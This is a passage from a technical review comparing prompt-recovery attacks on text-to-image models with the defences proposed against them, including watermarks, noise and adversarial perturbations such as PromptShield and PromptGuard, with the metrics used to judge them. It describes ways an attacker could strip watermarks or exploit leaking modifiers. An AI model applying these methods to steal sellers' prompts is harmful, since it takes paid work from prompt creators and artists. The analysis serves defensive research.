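Shen and colleagues also report pixel similarity, which is 1 minus the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values. It barely distinguishes good attacks from bad ones. Plain BLIP captions scored 0.89 and PromptStealer 0.90, although people rated the resulting pictures 1.65 and 4.45 out of 5. To reduce the influence of chance, Shen's team generated four pictures from each recovered prompt and averaged the scores. Mallick and colleagues averaged theirs over two random seeds.

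### Comparing prompts

Shen et al. and Deng et al. compare prompts by the cosine of their CLIP text vectors. Zhao et al. and Li et al. use SBERT (Sentence-BERT), a language network trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. CLIP was trained on captioned images, so its text vectors reflect the appearance of what a phrase describes as well as the phrase's meaning.

Modifier overlap, a stricter measure, is the Jaccard similarity of the two prompts' lists of modifiers. If the original prompt has ten modifiers, the recovered prompt has eight and they share five, the lists contain 13 different modifiers and the overlap is 5/13, or 0.38. Only exact matches count, so "digital art" does not match "digital painting". In Shen and colleagues' main test, CLIP Interrogator scored 0.52 for text similarity but only 0.01 for modifier overlap.

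A defence that protects only some modifiers needs a separate score for those modifiers, because the overall score can rise even when the defence works. In a test of a perturbation meant to hide artists' names, modifier overlap rose from 0.43 to 0.74 overall but fell from 0.49 to 0.06 for artists.

Zhao and colleagues count a recovered prompt as a success if its SBERT score is above 0.8, and the attack success rate is the share of prompts that succeed. This rate depends heavily on how many prompts score just above or below 0.8. PromptStealer had a mean SBERT score of 0.809 both when the researchers swapped the subject and when they merged prompts from several showcases, but its success rate was 54.2% in the first test and 75.0% in the second.

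The success rate also doesn't measure whether the recovered prompt reproduces the image. An attacker who finds different words that reproduce the showcase image perfectly may be counted as failing, despite having what a buyer would pay for.

### Ratings by people

Shen and colleagues asked two people to rate how closely the recovered pictures matched each of ten showcases, using this scale:

| Rating | Content | Style |
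|---|---|---|
| 1 | Different | Different |
| 2 | Some elements or themes in common | Notably different |
| 3 | Similar | Quite different |
| 4 | Similar, with differences in details such as the background | No major difference |
| 5 | Almost identical | Almost identical |

The two raters agreed well, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.90 (a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1). But the scale has no level for a picture with the right style and the wrong subject, which matters because buyers often want a prompt's style and plan to replace its subject.

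Zhao and colleagues used the same scale with 103 people. Each person compared 12 showcases with pictures from six methods, for a total of 72 pairs, without knowing which method produced each picture. The participants judged only similarity, and the researchers did not tell them that the study was about prompts. Li and colleagues used 30 cases and what they call a five-point scale from 0 to 5. That range has six whole numbers, so its averages are not directly comparable with those from a 1 to 5 scale.

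### Image-text similarity and two alternatives

Some studies of prompt recovery report image-text similarity, the cosine similarity between the CLIP text vector of the recovered prompt and the CLIP image vector of the picture generated from that prompt. Deng and colleagues found that on Lexica images this score had almost no correlation or a negative correlation with both image similarity and text similarity. They attribute this to CLIP's weakness in capturing style and other abstract qualities.

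A simpler reason may be that the formula includes neither the original prompt nor the showcase. An attack that returned "a red apple" for every showcase would score well as long as the generator could draw a red apple. This objection is weaker when the recovered prompt is compared with the showcase. Prometheus ranks modifiers by such a comparison, and its scores did correlate with closeness to the true prompt.

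Style similarity is one of two other measures that Deng and colleagues recommend. The measure, which they took from earlier work, is the cosine between two pictures' vectors from Contrastive Style Descriptors, a network whose training varies the content of pictures but preserves their style. They also use it in their subject-swap tests of reusability.

Prompt significance, their own measure, combines text and image similarity:

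PS = text × (image − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Prompt significance is text similarity multiplied by a rescaled image similarity. Text similarity is the CLIP similarity between the original and recovered prompts, and image similarity is the CLIP similarity between the showcase image and the picture generated from the recovered prompt. Because CLIP image scores fall in a narrow range, the metric rescales them as (image − floor)/(ceiling − floor). The floor is the showcase's average similarity to pictures from 100 unrelated prompts, and the ceiling is its similarity to a new picture from the original prompt. An unrelated picture therefore gets about 0 and a rerun of the original prompt gets 1. For example, if the floor is 0.50, the ceiling is 0.90 and the image similarity is 0.80, the rescaled value is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. With a text similarity of 0.70, the prompt significance is about 0.53.

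Dividing the published averages for prompt significance by those for text similarity gives a rough value for the fraction. These are the results for Lexica images and Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Method | Image similarity | Text similarity | Prompt significance | Implied fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptThief | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Textual inversion | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
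| PromptStealer | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| BLIP | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.39 |

The implied fractions are only approximate, because the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. A straight line through the image similarities and implied fractions of PromptThief and CLIP Interrogator would put the ceiling at about 1.06, but a cosine can't exceed 1. The actual floor and ceiling therefore can't be worked out from the table. PromptThief and PromptStealer have the same text similarity, so PromptThief's lead in prompt significance comes from image similarity.

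Prompt significance can miss attacks that copy an image's style without recovering the wording of its prompt. Textual inversion ties with PromptThief for the best style similarity but gets a prompt significance of only 0.11 because its text does not resemble the original. Prompt significance is useful for judging how much of a seller's wording has leaked, but style similarity is more relevant when an attacker only wants the look.

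Deng and colleagues evaluate a watermark for tracing stolen prompts by bit accuracy, the share of test images that a detector correctly classifies as having or lacking the watermark. Guessing would give about 0.5.

### Why scores differ between papers

Two papers can use the same attack, image collection and generator and still report very different scores. These are CLIP image similarities for MS-COCO and FLUX.1:

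| Attack | Li and colleagues | Mallick and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.885 | 0.703 |
| PH2P | 0.641 | 0.410 |

A likely reason is that the two studies attacked different kinds of images. Li and colleagues attacked new images that the generator had produced from the MS-COCO captions, while Mallick and colleagues attacked the original photographs. A generator can match its own output more easily than a photograph. Different versions of CLIP also give different scores.

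Mallick and colleagues describe the CLIP score in the PROVE study as text-image alignment in their abstract but list it under image similarity in their results. The values fit image similarity. CLIP cosine similarities between a picture and a matching text usually lie between about 0.2 and 0.35, but BLIP scored 0.703, and even PH2P's failed prompts scored above that range.

SBERT scores differ even more. PH2P scored 0.53 to 0.65 in Zhao and colleagues' tests, where its output was close to gibberish. In Li and colleagues' tests, it scored about 0.17 on Lexica and less than 0.05 on MS-COCO. SBERT is a family of networks, and the two teams may have used different ones or scaled the scores differently.

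The success threshold of 0.8 cannot be carried over from one paper to another. In Li and colleagues' main comparison, PromptMiner's highest average SBERT score was 0.751, below the threshold, even though its images had a CLIP similarity of 0.953 to the targets. On Zhao and colleagues' scale, gibberish scores only about 0.2 below the threshold.

The reliable comparisons are those within one paper, between attacks or defences tested on the same images with the same networks.

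### The clean or the altered original

A test of protection involves two versions of the showcase, the clean original and the altered copy that the attacker sees. If researchers compare the recovered picture with the altered copy, the score can get worse even when the attack recovers the same prompt as it would from the original. This problem is greatest when the perturbation targets CLIP and researchers also use CLIP to measure the result, because the perturbation moves the altered copy's CLIP vector, which lowers its similarity to almost any recovered picture.

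Shen and colleagues define image similarity using the "target image" and call the altered copy the "shielded image", so their scores appear to use the clean original. Deng and colleagues' scores appear to use it too, because their formulas refer to the original image throughout.

Zhao and colleagues do not specify whether the reference image in their defence tests was the clean original or the altered version, but their results suggest the altered one. When they added random noise to the showcases, LPIPS rose from 0.625 to 0.775, as if the attack had become much less effective, while the SBERT score fell only from 0.799 to 0.795. Prompts with nearly the same meaning should produce similar pictures, so most of the rise in LPIPS probably came from noise in the reference image. Li and colleagues do not specify the version either. In their test, LPIPS stayed at 0.420 under noise, which could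 mean that they used the clean original or that their noise was weaker.

Text similarity avoids the problem because the original prompt stays the same however the image is altered. SBERT similarity and the success rate are therefore more reliable evidence than the image scores in Zhao and colleagues' defence tests.

### Sample sizes

The studies differ greatly in size:

| Study | Images in the main tests | Repetition |
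|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | About 12,300 from Lexica; 10 marketplace prompts | Four pictures per recovered prompt |
| Deng and colleagues | 12,293 from Lexica; 10 marketplace prompts | Not stated |
| Zhao and colleagues | 24 from marketplaces; 50 public prompts for each of three generators | Three runs |
| Li and colleagues | 50 per dataset | Not stated |

An attack trained on the large Lexica sample may have seen prompts very similar to its test prompts. Shen and colleagues built the sample by sending 5,000 prompts to Lexica's search service, which returned the 50 most similar entries for each. They note that similar prompts probably come from one user refining an idea. They removed duplicate prompts and used 80% of the data for training and the rest for testing, but describe no step to keep near-duplicates on the same side of the split.

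PromptStealer's results on other data are consistent with an advantage from near-duplicates. Its modifier overlap fell from 0.43 on Lexica to 0.30 on DiffusionDB, another collection of Stable Diffusion images, and to 0.22 on marketplace prompts. Image similarity did not fall, however, so any such advantage seems to affect the wording more than the pictures.

Zhao and colleagues tested the defences on their 24 marketplace images. If these were independent random examples, a success rate of 62.5% would be compatible with a true rate between about 43% and 79%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the images come in eight sets of three, each set in a single style. Running the attack three times reduces the effect of chance in individual runs but adds no new styles. Comparisons between defences are somewhat more precise than this range suggests, since they all use the same images.

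Three runs on 24 images make 72 attempts, but some of the published percentages don't correspond to a whole number of successes out of 72. The 35.4% reported for two of the earlier attacks matches 17 successes in 48 attempts instead. The 67.9% reported for an attacker who switched to another captioner matches no whole number of successes out of either 72 or 48. Small differences between these rates therefore mean little.

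Li and colleagues' defence test probably used 50 images, because its scores without a defence are identical to PromptMiner's scores for the 50 Lexica prompts with the generator SDXL-Turbo.

### How visible the changes are

The mean squared error can also measure how far an altered showcase differs from the original. Engineers usually convert it to a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. For pixel values from 0 to 1 the formula is:

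PSNR = −10 · log₁₀(MSE)

Higher values mean smaller changes, and every 10 decibels corresponds to a tenfold difference in the error. Ordinary lossy image compression typically gives between 30 and 50 decibels. These are the values for the published defences, assuming that the reported errors use the scale from 0 to 1:

| Change to the showcase | MSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM against CLIP Interrogator (Shen and colleagues) | 0.0002 | 37.0 dB |
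| I-FGSM against PromptStealer (Shen and colleagues) | 0.0007 | 31.5 dB |
| Perturbation of at most 8/255 per value (Zhao and colleagues) | at most 0.00098 | at least 30.1 dB |
| Perturbation of at most 0.05 per value (Deng and colleagues) | at most 0.0025 | at least 26.0 dB |
| Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 25/255 (Zhao and colleagues) | about 0.0096 | about 20.2 dB |
| C&W against PromptStealer (Shen and colleagues) | 0.08 | 11.0 dB |

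The perturbation budget alone can overstate how much an image changes. Shen and colleagues set ε to 0.2, more than six times Zhao and colleagues' 8/255. But an MSE of 0.0007 corresponds to a typical change of only 0.026, or about 7 of 255 brightness levels. Most values must therefore have changed by far less than 0.2, and the overall change was no larger than Zhao and colleagues' budget allows.

The row for Deng and colleagues is based on reading their ε of 0.05 as a limit on the change to each value separately, although their definition also allows the L2 norm. The per-value reading is more plausible because an L2 change of 0.05, spread evenly over a 512 by 512 image, would alter each value by about 0.014 brightness levels, and saving the picture as an ordinary image file would erase it.

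Zhao and colleagues say they gave their random noise the same threshold as their computed perturbation to make the two similarly visible, but the settings in their appendix do not match this. The noise has a standard deviation of 25 levels, so about three quarters of its values exceed the perturbation's limit of 8, and its squared error is about ten times the most the perturbation could produce. Noise this strong makes the picture visibly grainy. The comparison therefore favours the noise, which was allowed to change the picture much more.

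C&W penalises large changes instead of setting a fixed limit on them. Shen and colleagues call its perturbation "invisible", which is hard to reconcile with its MSE of 0.08, equivalent to a typical change of 72 brightness levels. The pixel similarities in the same study imply an MSE of 0.10 to 0.12 between a showcase and a new picture made from a recovered prompt, so the altered showcase would be almost as far from the original as a different image.

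A different pixel scale might explain the figure. On a scale from −1 to 1, the PSNR would be 17 decibels, and the change would still be easy to see. On a scale from 0 to 255, the PSNR would be 59 decibels and the change would be invisible, but if the I-FGSM figures used that scale too, they would mean almost no change. The figure may also be an error.

PSNR is only a rough guide to what people notice. A change in a clear sky is much easier to see than an equally large one in foliage, but both get the same score. Asking people whether they can tell the clean and altered showcases apart would be a direct test. The raters in Shen and colleagues' and Zhao and colleagues' studies judged pictures made from recovered prompts, not the altered showcases.

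## Tests with noise, puzzle grids and visible watermarks

The simplest protections are edits that a seller can make with ordinary image software, without gradients or any knowledge of the attacker's model. Three studies each tested random noise, a puzzle effect that shifts parts of the picture, and a text watermark repeated across it. Zhao and colleagues tested these edits against the Prometheus attack, Li and colleagues against PromptMiner, and Mallick and colleagues against PROVE. The text watermark usually had the largest effect, but none of the edits stopped any of the attacks.

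### The three alterations

To test noise, Zhao and colleagues changed every pixel value by a random amount drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 25 brightness levels. They say this noise matches the strength of PromptGuard, the computed perturbation they propose in the same study, but its standard deviation is about three times PromptGuard's limit of 8 levels. Noise within that limit would presumably have had even less effect.

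The puzzle effect divides the picture into a 4×4 grid and shifts each of the 16 tiles slightly in a random direction. Zhao et al. and Li et al. both set its "variability" to 3 without giving a unit. In a 512-pixel-wide picture, each tile is 128 pixels wide, so if the unit is pixels, each tile moves by about 2% of its width. The picture looks like a jigsaw with slightly loose pieces, and every object is still easy to recognise.

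The watermark repeats "@watermark" across the picture in font size 20, with gaps of 20 between rows and 30 between columns. Mallick and colleagues use semi-transparent text and the same 4×4 grid, but they don't give a noise level or text size, so their noise and watermark may be stronger or weaker.

Sellers on PromptBase already use two of these edits. Zhao and colleagues took the puzzle effect from a listing for bold graphic illustrations and the repeated text from one for relaxing summer animals. Li and colleagues credit the set of edits to Zhao and colleagues. Mallick and colleagues credit it to Shen and colleagues, but Shen and colleagues tested only computed perturbations.

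### Results in the three studies

The studies used different measures, so the scores below are comparable only within a row. Higher scores mean a more successful attack.

| Attack and images | Measure | Unaltered | Noise | Puzzle | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, marketplaces | Success rate | 62.5% | 58.3% | 61.1% | 41.7% |
| PromptMiner, Lexica | CLIP similarity | 0.911 | 0.903 | 0.902 | 0.887 |
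| PROVE, MS-COCO, FLUX.1 | DINO similarity | 0.660 | 0.632 | 0.635 | 0.566 |
| PROVE, MS-COCO, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | DINO similarity | 0.615 | 0.603 | 0.610 | 0.540 |
| PROVE, Lexica, FLUX.1 | DINO similarity | 0.741 | 0.708 | 0.712 | 0.657 |
| PROVE, Lexica, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | DINO similarity | 0.611 | 0.608 | 0.604 | 0.555 |

The watermark had the largest effect in every row. In PROVE's tests it also lowered DINO similarity more than a perturbation computed against CLIP did.

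The Prometheus rates match 45 successes in 72 attempts (three runs on each of 24 images) without alterations, 42 with noise, 44 with the puzzle effect and 30 with the watermark. The watermark's reduction of 15 successes, equivalent to five of the 24 images, is substantial, but the wording of the recovered prompts changed less than this suggests. Prometheus's average SBERT score fell only from 0.799 on unaltered images to 0.788 with the watermark. Because the success threshold was 0.8, this small drop was apparently enough to push many prompts below it.

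### How large the losses are

These losses can be judged against the gap between a strong attack and a weak one. All three studies also include results for BLIP, which only writes a caption, on unaltered images. The next table gives each loss as a percentage of the attack's score on unaltered images. The last column divides the loss from the watermark by the attack's lead over BLIP, so 100% would mean that the attack did no better on watermarked images than BLIP did on unaltered ones.

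| Attack and images | Noise | Puzzle | Watermark | BLIP's score, unaltered images | Watermark loss as share of lead over BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, marketplaces | 6.7% | 2.2% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 45% |
| PromptMiner, Lexica | 0.9% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 0.749 | 15% |
| PROVE, MS-COCO, FLUX.1 | 4.2% | 3.8% | 14.2% | 0.426 | 40% |
| PROVE, MS-COCO, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2.0% | 0.8% | 12.2% | 0.480 | 56% |
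| PROVE, Lexica, FLUX.1 | 4.5% | 3.9% | 11.3% | 0.535 | 41% |
| PROVE, Lexica, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.5% | 1.1% | 9.2% | 0.480 | 43% |

By this standard, the watermark removed roughly half of the advantage that Prometheus and PROVE had over a plain caption, but much less of PromptMiner's. Noise and the puzzle effect never removed more than about a sixth of any method's advantage.

Two of the three attacks did better on watermarked images than stronger competitors did on clean ones. Prometheus succeeded with 41.7% of watermarked showcases, slightly more than PromptStealer's 37.5% on clean ones. PromptMiner scored 0.887 on watermarked images, above CLIP Interrogator's 0.856 on clean ones. PROVE, however, scored 0.566 on watermarked MS-COCO photographs, below the 0.578 that a vision-language model's plain description scored on clean ones. On these photographs, the watermark lowered PROVE's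 score by more than its checking had raised it above the plain description's. None of the three studies ran the weaker attacks on altered images, so a watermark might affect a plain description just as much.

The choice of proxy model, which has nothing to do with protection, can change the success rate as much as noise or the puzzle does. The Prometheus tests appear to have used Stable Diffusion 3.5 as the proxy, because their scores for unaltered images are identical to those for that proxy in the main comparison. With ShuttleDiffusion as the proxy, the success rate on the same clean images was 54.2%. Changing the proxy made twice as much difference as adding noise, but less than half as much as adding the watermark.

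Li and colleagues provide a similar check by replacing the small vision-language model inside PromptMiner while leaving the images unaltered. With GPT-4o, SBERT similarity fell from 0.591 to 0.568. With the original model, noise lowered it to 0.572 and the puzzle effect to 0.561. A larger version of the original model raised LPIPS from 0.420 to 0.447, slightly more than the watermark did. Neither replacement lowered CLIP similarity by more than 0.001, so the watermark's reduction of 0.024 is harder to dismiss.

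PROVE's results on Flickr30K photographs also suggest how much scores vary by chance. The puzzle effect raised DINO similarity from 0.610 to 0.619 with FLUX.1 and from 0.593 to 0.597 with Stable Diffusion 3.5. Shifting the tiles is unlikely to have helped the attack, so differences of about 0.01 probably mean little. The watermark lowered the same two scores by 0.059 and 0.053.

### Pictures and wording

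The watermark's effect is clearest in comparisons of pictures. In comparisons of wording, the order of the three alterations changes from one test to another. These are the SBERT similarities between the recovered and original prompts:

| Attack and images | Unaltered | Noise | Puzzle | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, marketplaces | 0.799 | 0.795 | 0.799 | 0.788 |
| PromptMiner, Lexica | 0.591 | 0.572 | 0.561 | 0.583 |
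| PROVE, Lexica, FLUX.1 | 0.470 | 0.447 | 0.453 | 0.446 |
| PROVE, Lexica, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.493 | 0.457 | 0.482 | 0.462 |

For PromptMiner, the watermark changed the wording of the recovered prompt least, although it lowered image similarity most. For PROVE with Stable Diffusion 3.5, noise changed the wording slightly more than the watermark did. The image scores therefore overstate how much a watermark is likely to help a seller who mainly wants to keep the prompt text secret.

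The image scores may exaggerate the watermark's effect if the researchers compared the recovered picture with the watermarked copy. This probably happened in the Prometheus tests but is less likely for PromptMiner, because Li and colleagues' LPIPS did not change at about the same noise level that Zhao and colleagues used.

### Why a watermark may mislead an attack

Mallick and colleagues point out that a watermark adds content to the picture. A captioner may mention the writing, and an image generator given that caption may then draw writing. One extra phrase in a long prompt would change its SBERT score only slightly, but it could put letters all over the picture. That would fit PromptMiner's results, where the watermark affected the image more than the text.

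Prometheus's design could make the problem worse. If one of its 400 captions contains the phrase "white text", the phrase becomes a candidate modifier, and CLIP is likely to rank it highly because the showcase does contain text. When the proxy model draws a picture with text in it, that picture may look more like the watermarked showcase, in which case the attack keeps the phrase. Both checks are meant to remove wrong modifiers, but here they could keep one that describes the watermark.

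PROVE might have the same weakness. Its CLIP test removes claims that the image does not support, so it might not remove a mention of a visible watermark. PROVE's descriptions of image regions also seem to routinely note whether there is text. The recovered prompts for a clean photograph of a dog in a lake and a generated picture of a doorway both include "no text", so the attack would probably report text when it is there.

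PromptMiner's instructions may have given it some protection against the watermark. The vision-language model that rewrites the prompts is instructed to name up to two things to exclude, with "no watermark, no text" as the example. A generator that followed this would omit the watermark's letters, although some generators handle negation badly and might draw them instead. The instructions were already part of the attack and were not added in response to the watermark.

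All of this is conjecture. The three studies measured how much the scores fell, but none counted how many recovered prompts mentioned text or a watermark. Counting them would be easy and would test the explanation directly.

### Why noise and shifted tiles do little

Li and colleagues attribute PromptMiner's resistance to the fact that it relies on an image's meaning, which small changes to the pixels don't alter. Mallick and colleagues predict that PROVE will be resistant for the same reason. A koala is still recognisable after noise is added to the image or its ear is moved by a few pixels.

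Shrinking the picture before encoding it probably helps as well. Most versions of CLIP reduce it to 224 by 224 pixels. If the original is 512 by 512, each new pixel is roughly an average of five old ones. Independent random changes partly cancel in an average, so noise with a standard deviation of 25 levels falls to about 11. A larger original would lose even more of its noise.

Noise can still affect the choice of modifiers. A grainy picture might lead a model to add "film grain", which PromptMiner's instructions list as an example of a style term. This could explain part of the small fall in PromptMiner's SBERT score under noise, but Li and colleagues did not examine which words changed.

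None of the three studies tested whether attacks based on meaning are especially resistant, which would require running the same alterations against an attack that depends on fine detail. Textual inversion and PH2P could serve as that comparison because they fit a prompt to the diffusion model's own compressed version of the image. Zhao and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that nobody designed these alterations to prevent prompt recovery, and that their effects may not carry over to a captioner.

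For the puzzle effect, Mallick and colleagues predict more specifically that PROVE will still count objects correctly, because each object remains recognisable within its tile. But they expect it to make more mistakes about the objects' positions, which it calculates from the boxes around them. The study reports only scores for whole prompts and pictures, so it does not show whether this happened. The slightly higher scores on Flickr30K suggest that any such mistakes had little effect on the final picture.

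### If the attacker edits the image first

In all three studies the attacker fed the altered image straight into an unchanged attack. A real attacker can see a watermark and has several easy ways to deal with it. Image-editing software can fill in the areas under the letters, which would be easy to locate here because the same word repeats at a fixed font size and regular spacing. The attacker could instead tell a vision-language model to ignore the overlaid text, or delete words such as "text" and "watermark" from the recovered prompt by hand. Blurring reduces noise, and software can realign shifted tiles.

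Removing the watermark might leave marks, especially where the letters cover fine detail, so it would not necessarily restore the original success rate. But if the rate drops mainly because the recovered prompt contains unwanted phrases about writing, deleting those phrases should reverse much of the drop. The fall from 62.5% to 41.7% is therefore probably larger than a seller could expect against an attacker who takes a minute to look at the image.

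Stronger alterations might hinder prompt recovery more, but each study tested only one setting of each edit. The results therefore do not show how the effect grows with larger text, less transparent letters or bigger shifts. Zhao and colleagues chose settings that they thought would leave the subject and style clear to a viewer, but did not ask buyers. Covering more of the picture would also hide more of what the seller is advertising.

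The visible watermark is also the easiest of the three for a seller to use on PromptBase, which provides a watermark editor but otherwise discourages edits to example images. However, an attacker can see exactly what to remove, which isn't the case with the hidden watermarks that some researchers use to trace stolen prompts.

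## Tests in which the defender knows the attacker's model

A seller who knew which model an attacker would use could compute a perturbation against that model instead of relying on ordinary edits. Researchers have tested three defences under this assumption. PromptShield, by Shen and colleagues, and TokenGuard, by Deng and colleagues, target the classifier that PromptStealer uses to identify modifiers. PromptGuard, by Zhao and colleagues, targets the captioner and the CLIP encoder in Prometheus. The attacker in these tests runs the same model as the defender and does not try to counter the perturbation, so the results are probably close to the best that each defence can achieve.

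| Defence | Target model | Aim of the perturbation | Algorithm | Limit per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield | PromptStealer's classifier | Make the classifier return the true modifiers without the artists | I-FGSM, 100 steps | 0.2 |
| PromptShield, C&W version | PromptStealer's classifier | The same | C&W, 100 steps | None |
| PromptGuard | BLIP and CLIP | Make the image's vectors unlike those of the original | BIM, 200 steps | 8/255, or about 0.03 |
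| TokenGuard, white-box version | PromptStealer's classifier | Lower the scores of rare, influential modifiers | Not stated | 0.05 |

### PromptShield and the artists' names

PromptShield could hide any of the 7,672 modifiers that PromptStealer's classifier can recognize. Shen and colleagues chose to hide artists' names because they strongly affect style and hiding them also protects the artists' interests. These names make up about 14% of the modifiers in an average Lexica prompt.

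The defender takes the true list of modifiers, deletes the artists and computes a perturbation that makes the classifier return what is left. The aim is to remove the artists without putting other artists in their place. Shen and colleagues describe this target in words. The standard loss for a classifier with many independent labels would express it as:

L(x) = −Σₖ [ yₖ · log fₖ(x) + (1 − yₖ) · log(1 − fₖ(x)) ]

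Here fₖ(x) is the classifier's score for modifier k on image x. The target yₖ is 1 for every true modifier that is not an artist and 0 for every other label, including the true artists. The defender changes the pixels to minimize L.

The next table gives the results for PromptStealer. The first six rows show modifier overlap.

| Measure | Unprotected | I-FGSM | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artist | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
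| Medium | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Movement | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Trending | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Flavor | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| All modifiers | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Text similarity | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Image similarity | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Human rating, 1 to 5 | 4.45 | 1.85 | 2.50 |

With I-FGSM, artists' names almost disappeared from the recovered prompts, and people found the pictures generated from those prompts much less like the showcase. But the attacker recovered the other modifiers far more accurately than it did from the unprotected image.

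### Why the other modifiers leak

Shen and colleagues expected this increase. They suggest that when an image contains less information about artists, the classifier has more capacity to predict everything else. This is unlikely, because the perturbation doesn't change the classifier's weights, and the classifier scores each modifier separately. A simpler explanation is that the perturbation's target is the correct list of modifiers without the artists, so the perturbation adds evidence for every other true modifier and removes evidence for every wrong one.

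An invented example with five true modifiers shows the effect. The classifier returns every modifier with a score above 0.6.

| Modifier | In the true prompt? | Score, unprotected | Score, protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| greg rutkowski | Yes, artist | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| highly detailed | Yes | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| sharp focus | Yes | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| digital painting | Yes | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| concept art | Yes | 0.40 | 0.95 |
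| 8k | No | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| octane render | No | 0.65 | 0.02 |

From the unprotected image, the attacker recovers three of the five true modifiers and two wrong ones. The true and recovered lists contain seven different modifiers and share three, so their overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. From the protected image, the attacker recovers every true modifier except the hidden name, and no wrong ones, which raises the overlap to 4/5, or 0.80. The seller's protection hides the name but exposes two true modifiers that the attack missed in the unprotected image.

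If the perturbation worked perfectly on real prompts, the average overlap would be about 0.86, because artists make up 14% of the modifiers. The measured overlap of 0.74 is fairly close to that maximum. Part of the gap must come from rare modifiers that the classifier has no label for.

One of Shen and colleagues' examples shows that a protected image can still leak much of its prompt. The prompt describes a big cat guarding the entrance to a temple and has 14 modifiers, four of which they count as artists. PromptStealer recovered all four artists and eight of the other ten modifiers from the unprotected image, but it described the subject as a Japanese temple in a forest and left out the cat. It recovered none of the four artists from the protected image, but it recovered all ten other modifiers, including "character art" and "waterfalls", which it had missed before, and gave the subject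 as "a cat in a japanese garden". The ten also included another artist, Cory Loftis, whose name was apparently missing from the list that Shen and colleagues used to sort the modifiers.

The defender could avoid most of the leak by using a different target. They could run the classifier on the clean image, delete the artists from its output, and use the rest as the target, including the classifier's mistakes. In the invented example, the attacker would then get "highly detailed", "sharp focus", "8k" and "octane render", for an overlap of 2/7, or 0.29. Shen and colleagues did not test this version.

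### How much the pictures changed

The human rating of 1.85 is close to the 1.65 that a plain BLIP caption received. Both figures come from two people who rated ten images, so the difference means little, but the fall from 4.45 to 1.85 is too large to dismiss.

The missing artists' names may not explain the whole fall in ratings. On the rating scale, 3 means similar content in a quite different style, so a perturbation that affected only style should have produced ratings of about 3. The average was below 2, which suggests that the content changed too. In another example, the recovered subject changed from "portrait of a rugged pirate" to "a pirate", although the defender had not targeted the network that generates the subject. Deleting only the artists' names from the prompt recovered from the unprotected image, then generating pictures from it, would show how much of the fall those names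 explain.

### The C&W version

Shen and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) method with the same target, but overall modifier overlap fell to 0.21 instead of rising to 0.74.

A seller might prefer that result, but the optimisation missed its target, since full success would have raised the overlap. If the reported mean squared error of 0.08 is right, the change to the image probably destroyed much of the evidence for every modifier, so the classifier defaulted to common ones. The results for individual modifiers fit this explanation. Overlap stayed at 0.42 in the trending category, where "artstation" is by far the most common entry. For the cat at the temple, "artstation" was the only modifier PromptStealer returned, and the original prompt didn't contain it.

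The C&W version hid more of the prompt's wording, but pictures made from the recovered prompts were closer to the showcase, with an image similarity of 0.74 against 0.71 and a human rating of 2.50 against 1.85. The recovered prompts also kept slightly more artists. This fits Shen and colleagues' view that artists affect the look of a picture more than most other modifiers do, although the difference in image similarity is small.

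### PromptShield against CLIP Interrogator

In a longer technical report, Shen and colleagues also tested PromptShield against CLIP Interrogator, again using I-FGSM. Text similarity fell from 0.52 to 0.33, image similarity from 0.77 to 0.51 and the human rating from 2.95 to 2.00. The image changed even less than in the I-FGSM test against PromptStealer. Even without protection, CLIP Interrogator recovered almost none of the prompt's modifiers, with an overlap of about 0.01.

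An image similarity of 0.51 is well below the 0.65 for a plain BLIP caption, so the chosen modifiers were worse than none. For the cat at the temple, they included "holography", "m 1 abrams tank" and "brain scan". CLIP Interrogator chose from 77,616 modifiers in this test, so even a small change to the image's CLIP vector can probably move an unrelated phrase to the top.

An attacker can easily notice such errors. Shen and colleagues target modifiers partly because a person can't easily tell which ones are wrong or missing. That reasoning works for a missing artist's name, but not for a tank in the prompt recovered from a picture of a temple. The attacker could delete the odd phrases and keep the caption. In the pirate example, the caption was "a man with long hair and a beard" both with and without protection.

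### Objections to PromptShield

Zhao and colleagues make four objections to PromptShield:

- It assumes that the attacker trains a modifier classifier, which Prometheus does not.
- It requires full access to that classifier, which a seller rarely has.
- It assumes that the prompt names an artist, which many marketplace prompts do not.
- It protects only the artists and leaves the other modifiers exposed.

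The version for CLIP Interrogator partly answers the first objection, because that tool has no trained classifier. The need for access is a fair criticism, but it applies equally to PromptGuard, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge.

Zhao and colleagues understate the objections about artists. If a prompt names no artist, there is nothing to delete, so the perturbation's target becomes the complete list of true modifiers. The perturbation would then help the attacker recover the whole list. The PromptBase prompt for tiny clay icons, for example, names no artist. For such prompts, a seller would have to choose other modifiers to hide. The method allows this, but Shen and colleagues tested it only with artists.

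Common names are also easy to guess. "Greg rutkowski" occurs 11,552 times in the 61,467 Lexica prompts, and the combination of Artgerm, Greg Rutkowski and Alphonse Mucha occurs another 6,237 times. An attacker who suspects that a name is missing could try the most popular ones and compare the pictures.

### PromptGuard

PromptGuard doesn't use the prompt at all. It tries to make the vectors that the attacker's networks compute from the protected image as different as possible from those of the original. The defender minimises:

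α · cos( B(s), B(ŝ) ) + β · cos( C(s), C(ŝ) ), with every value of ŝ within ε of s

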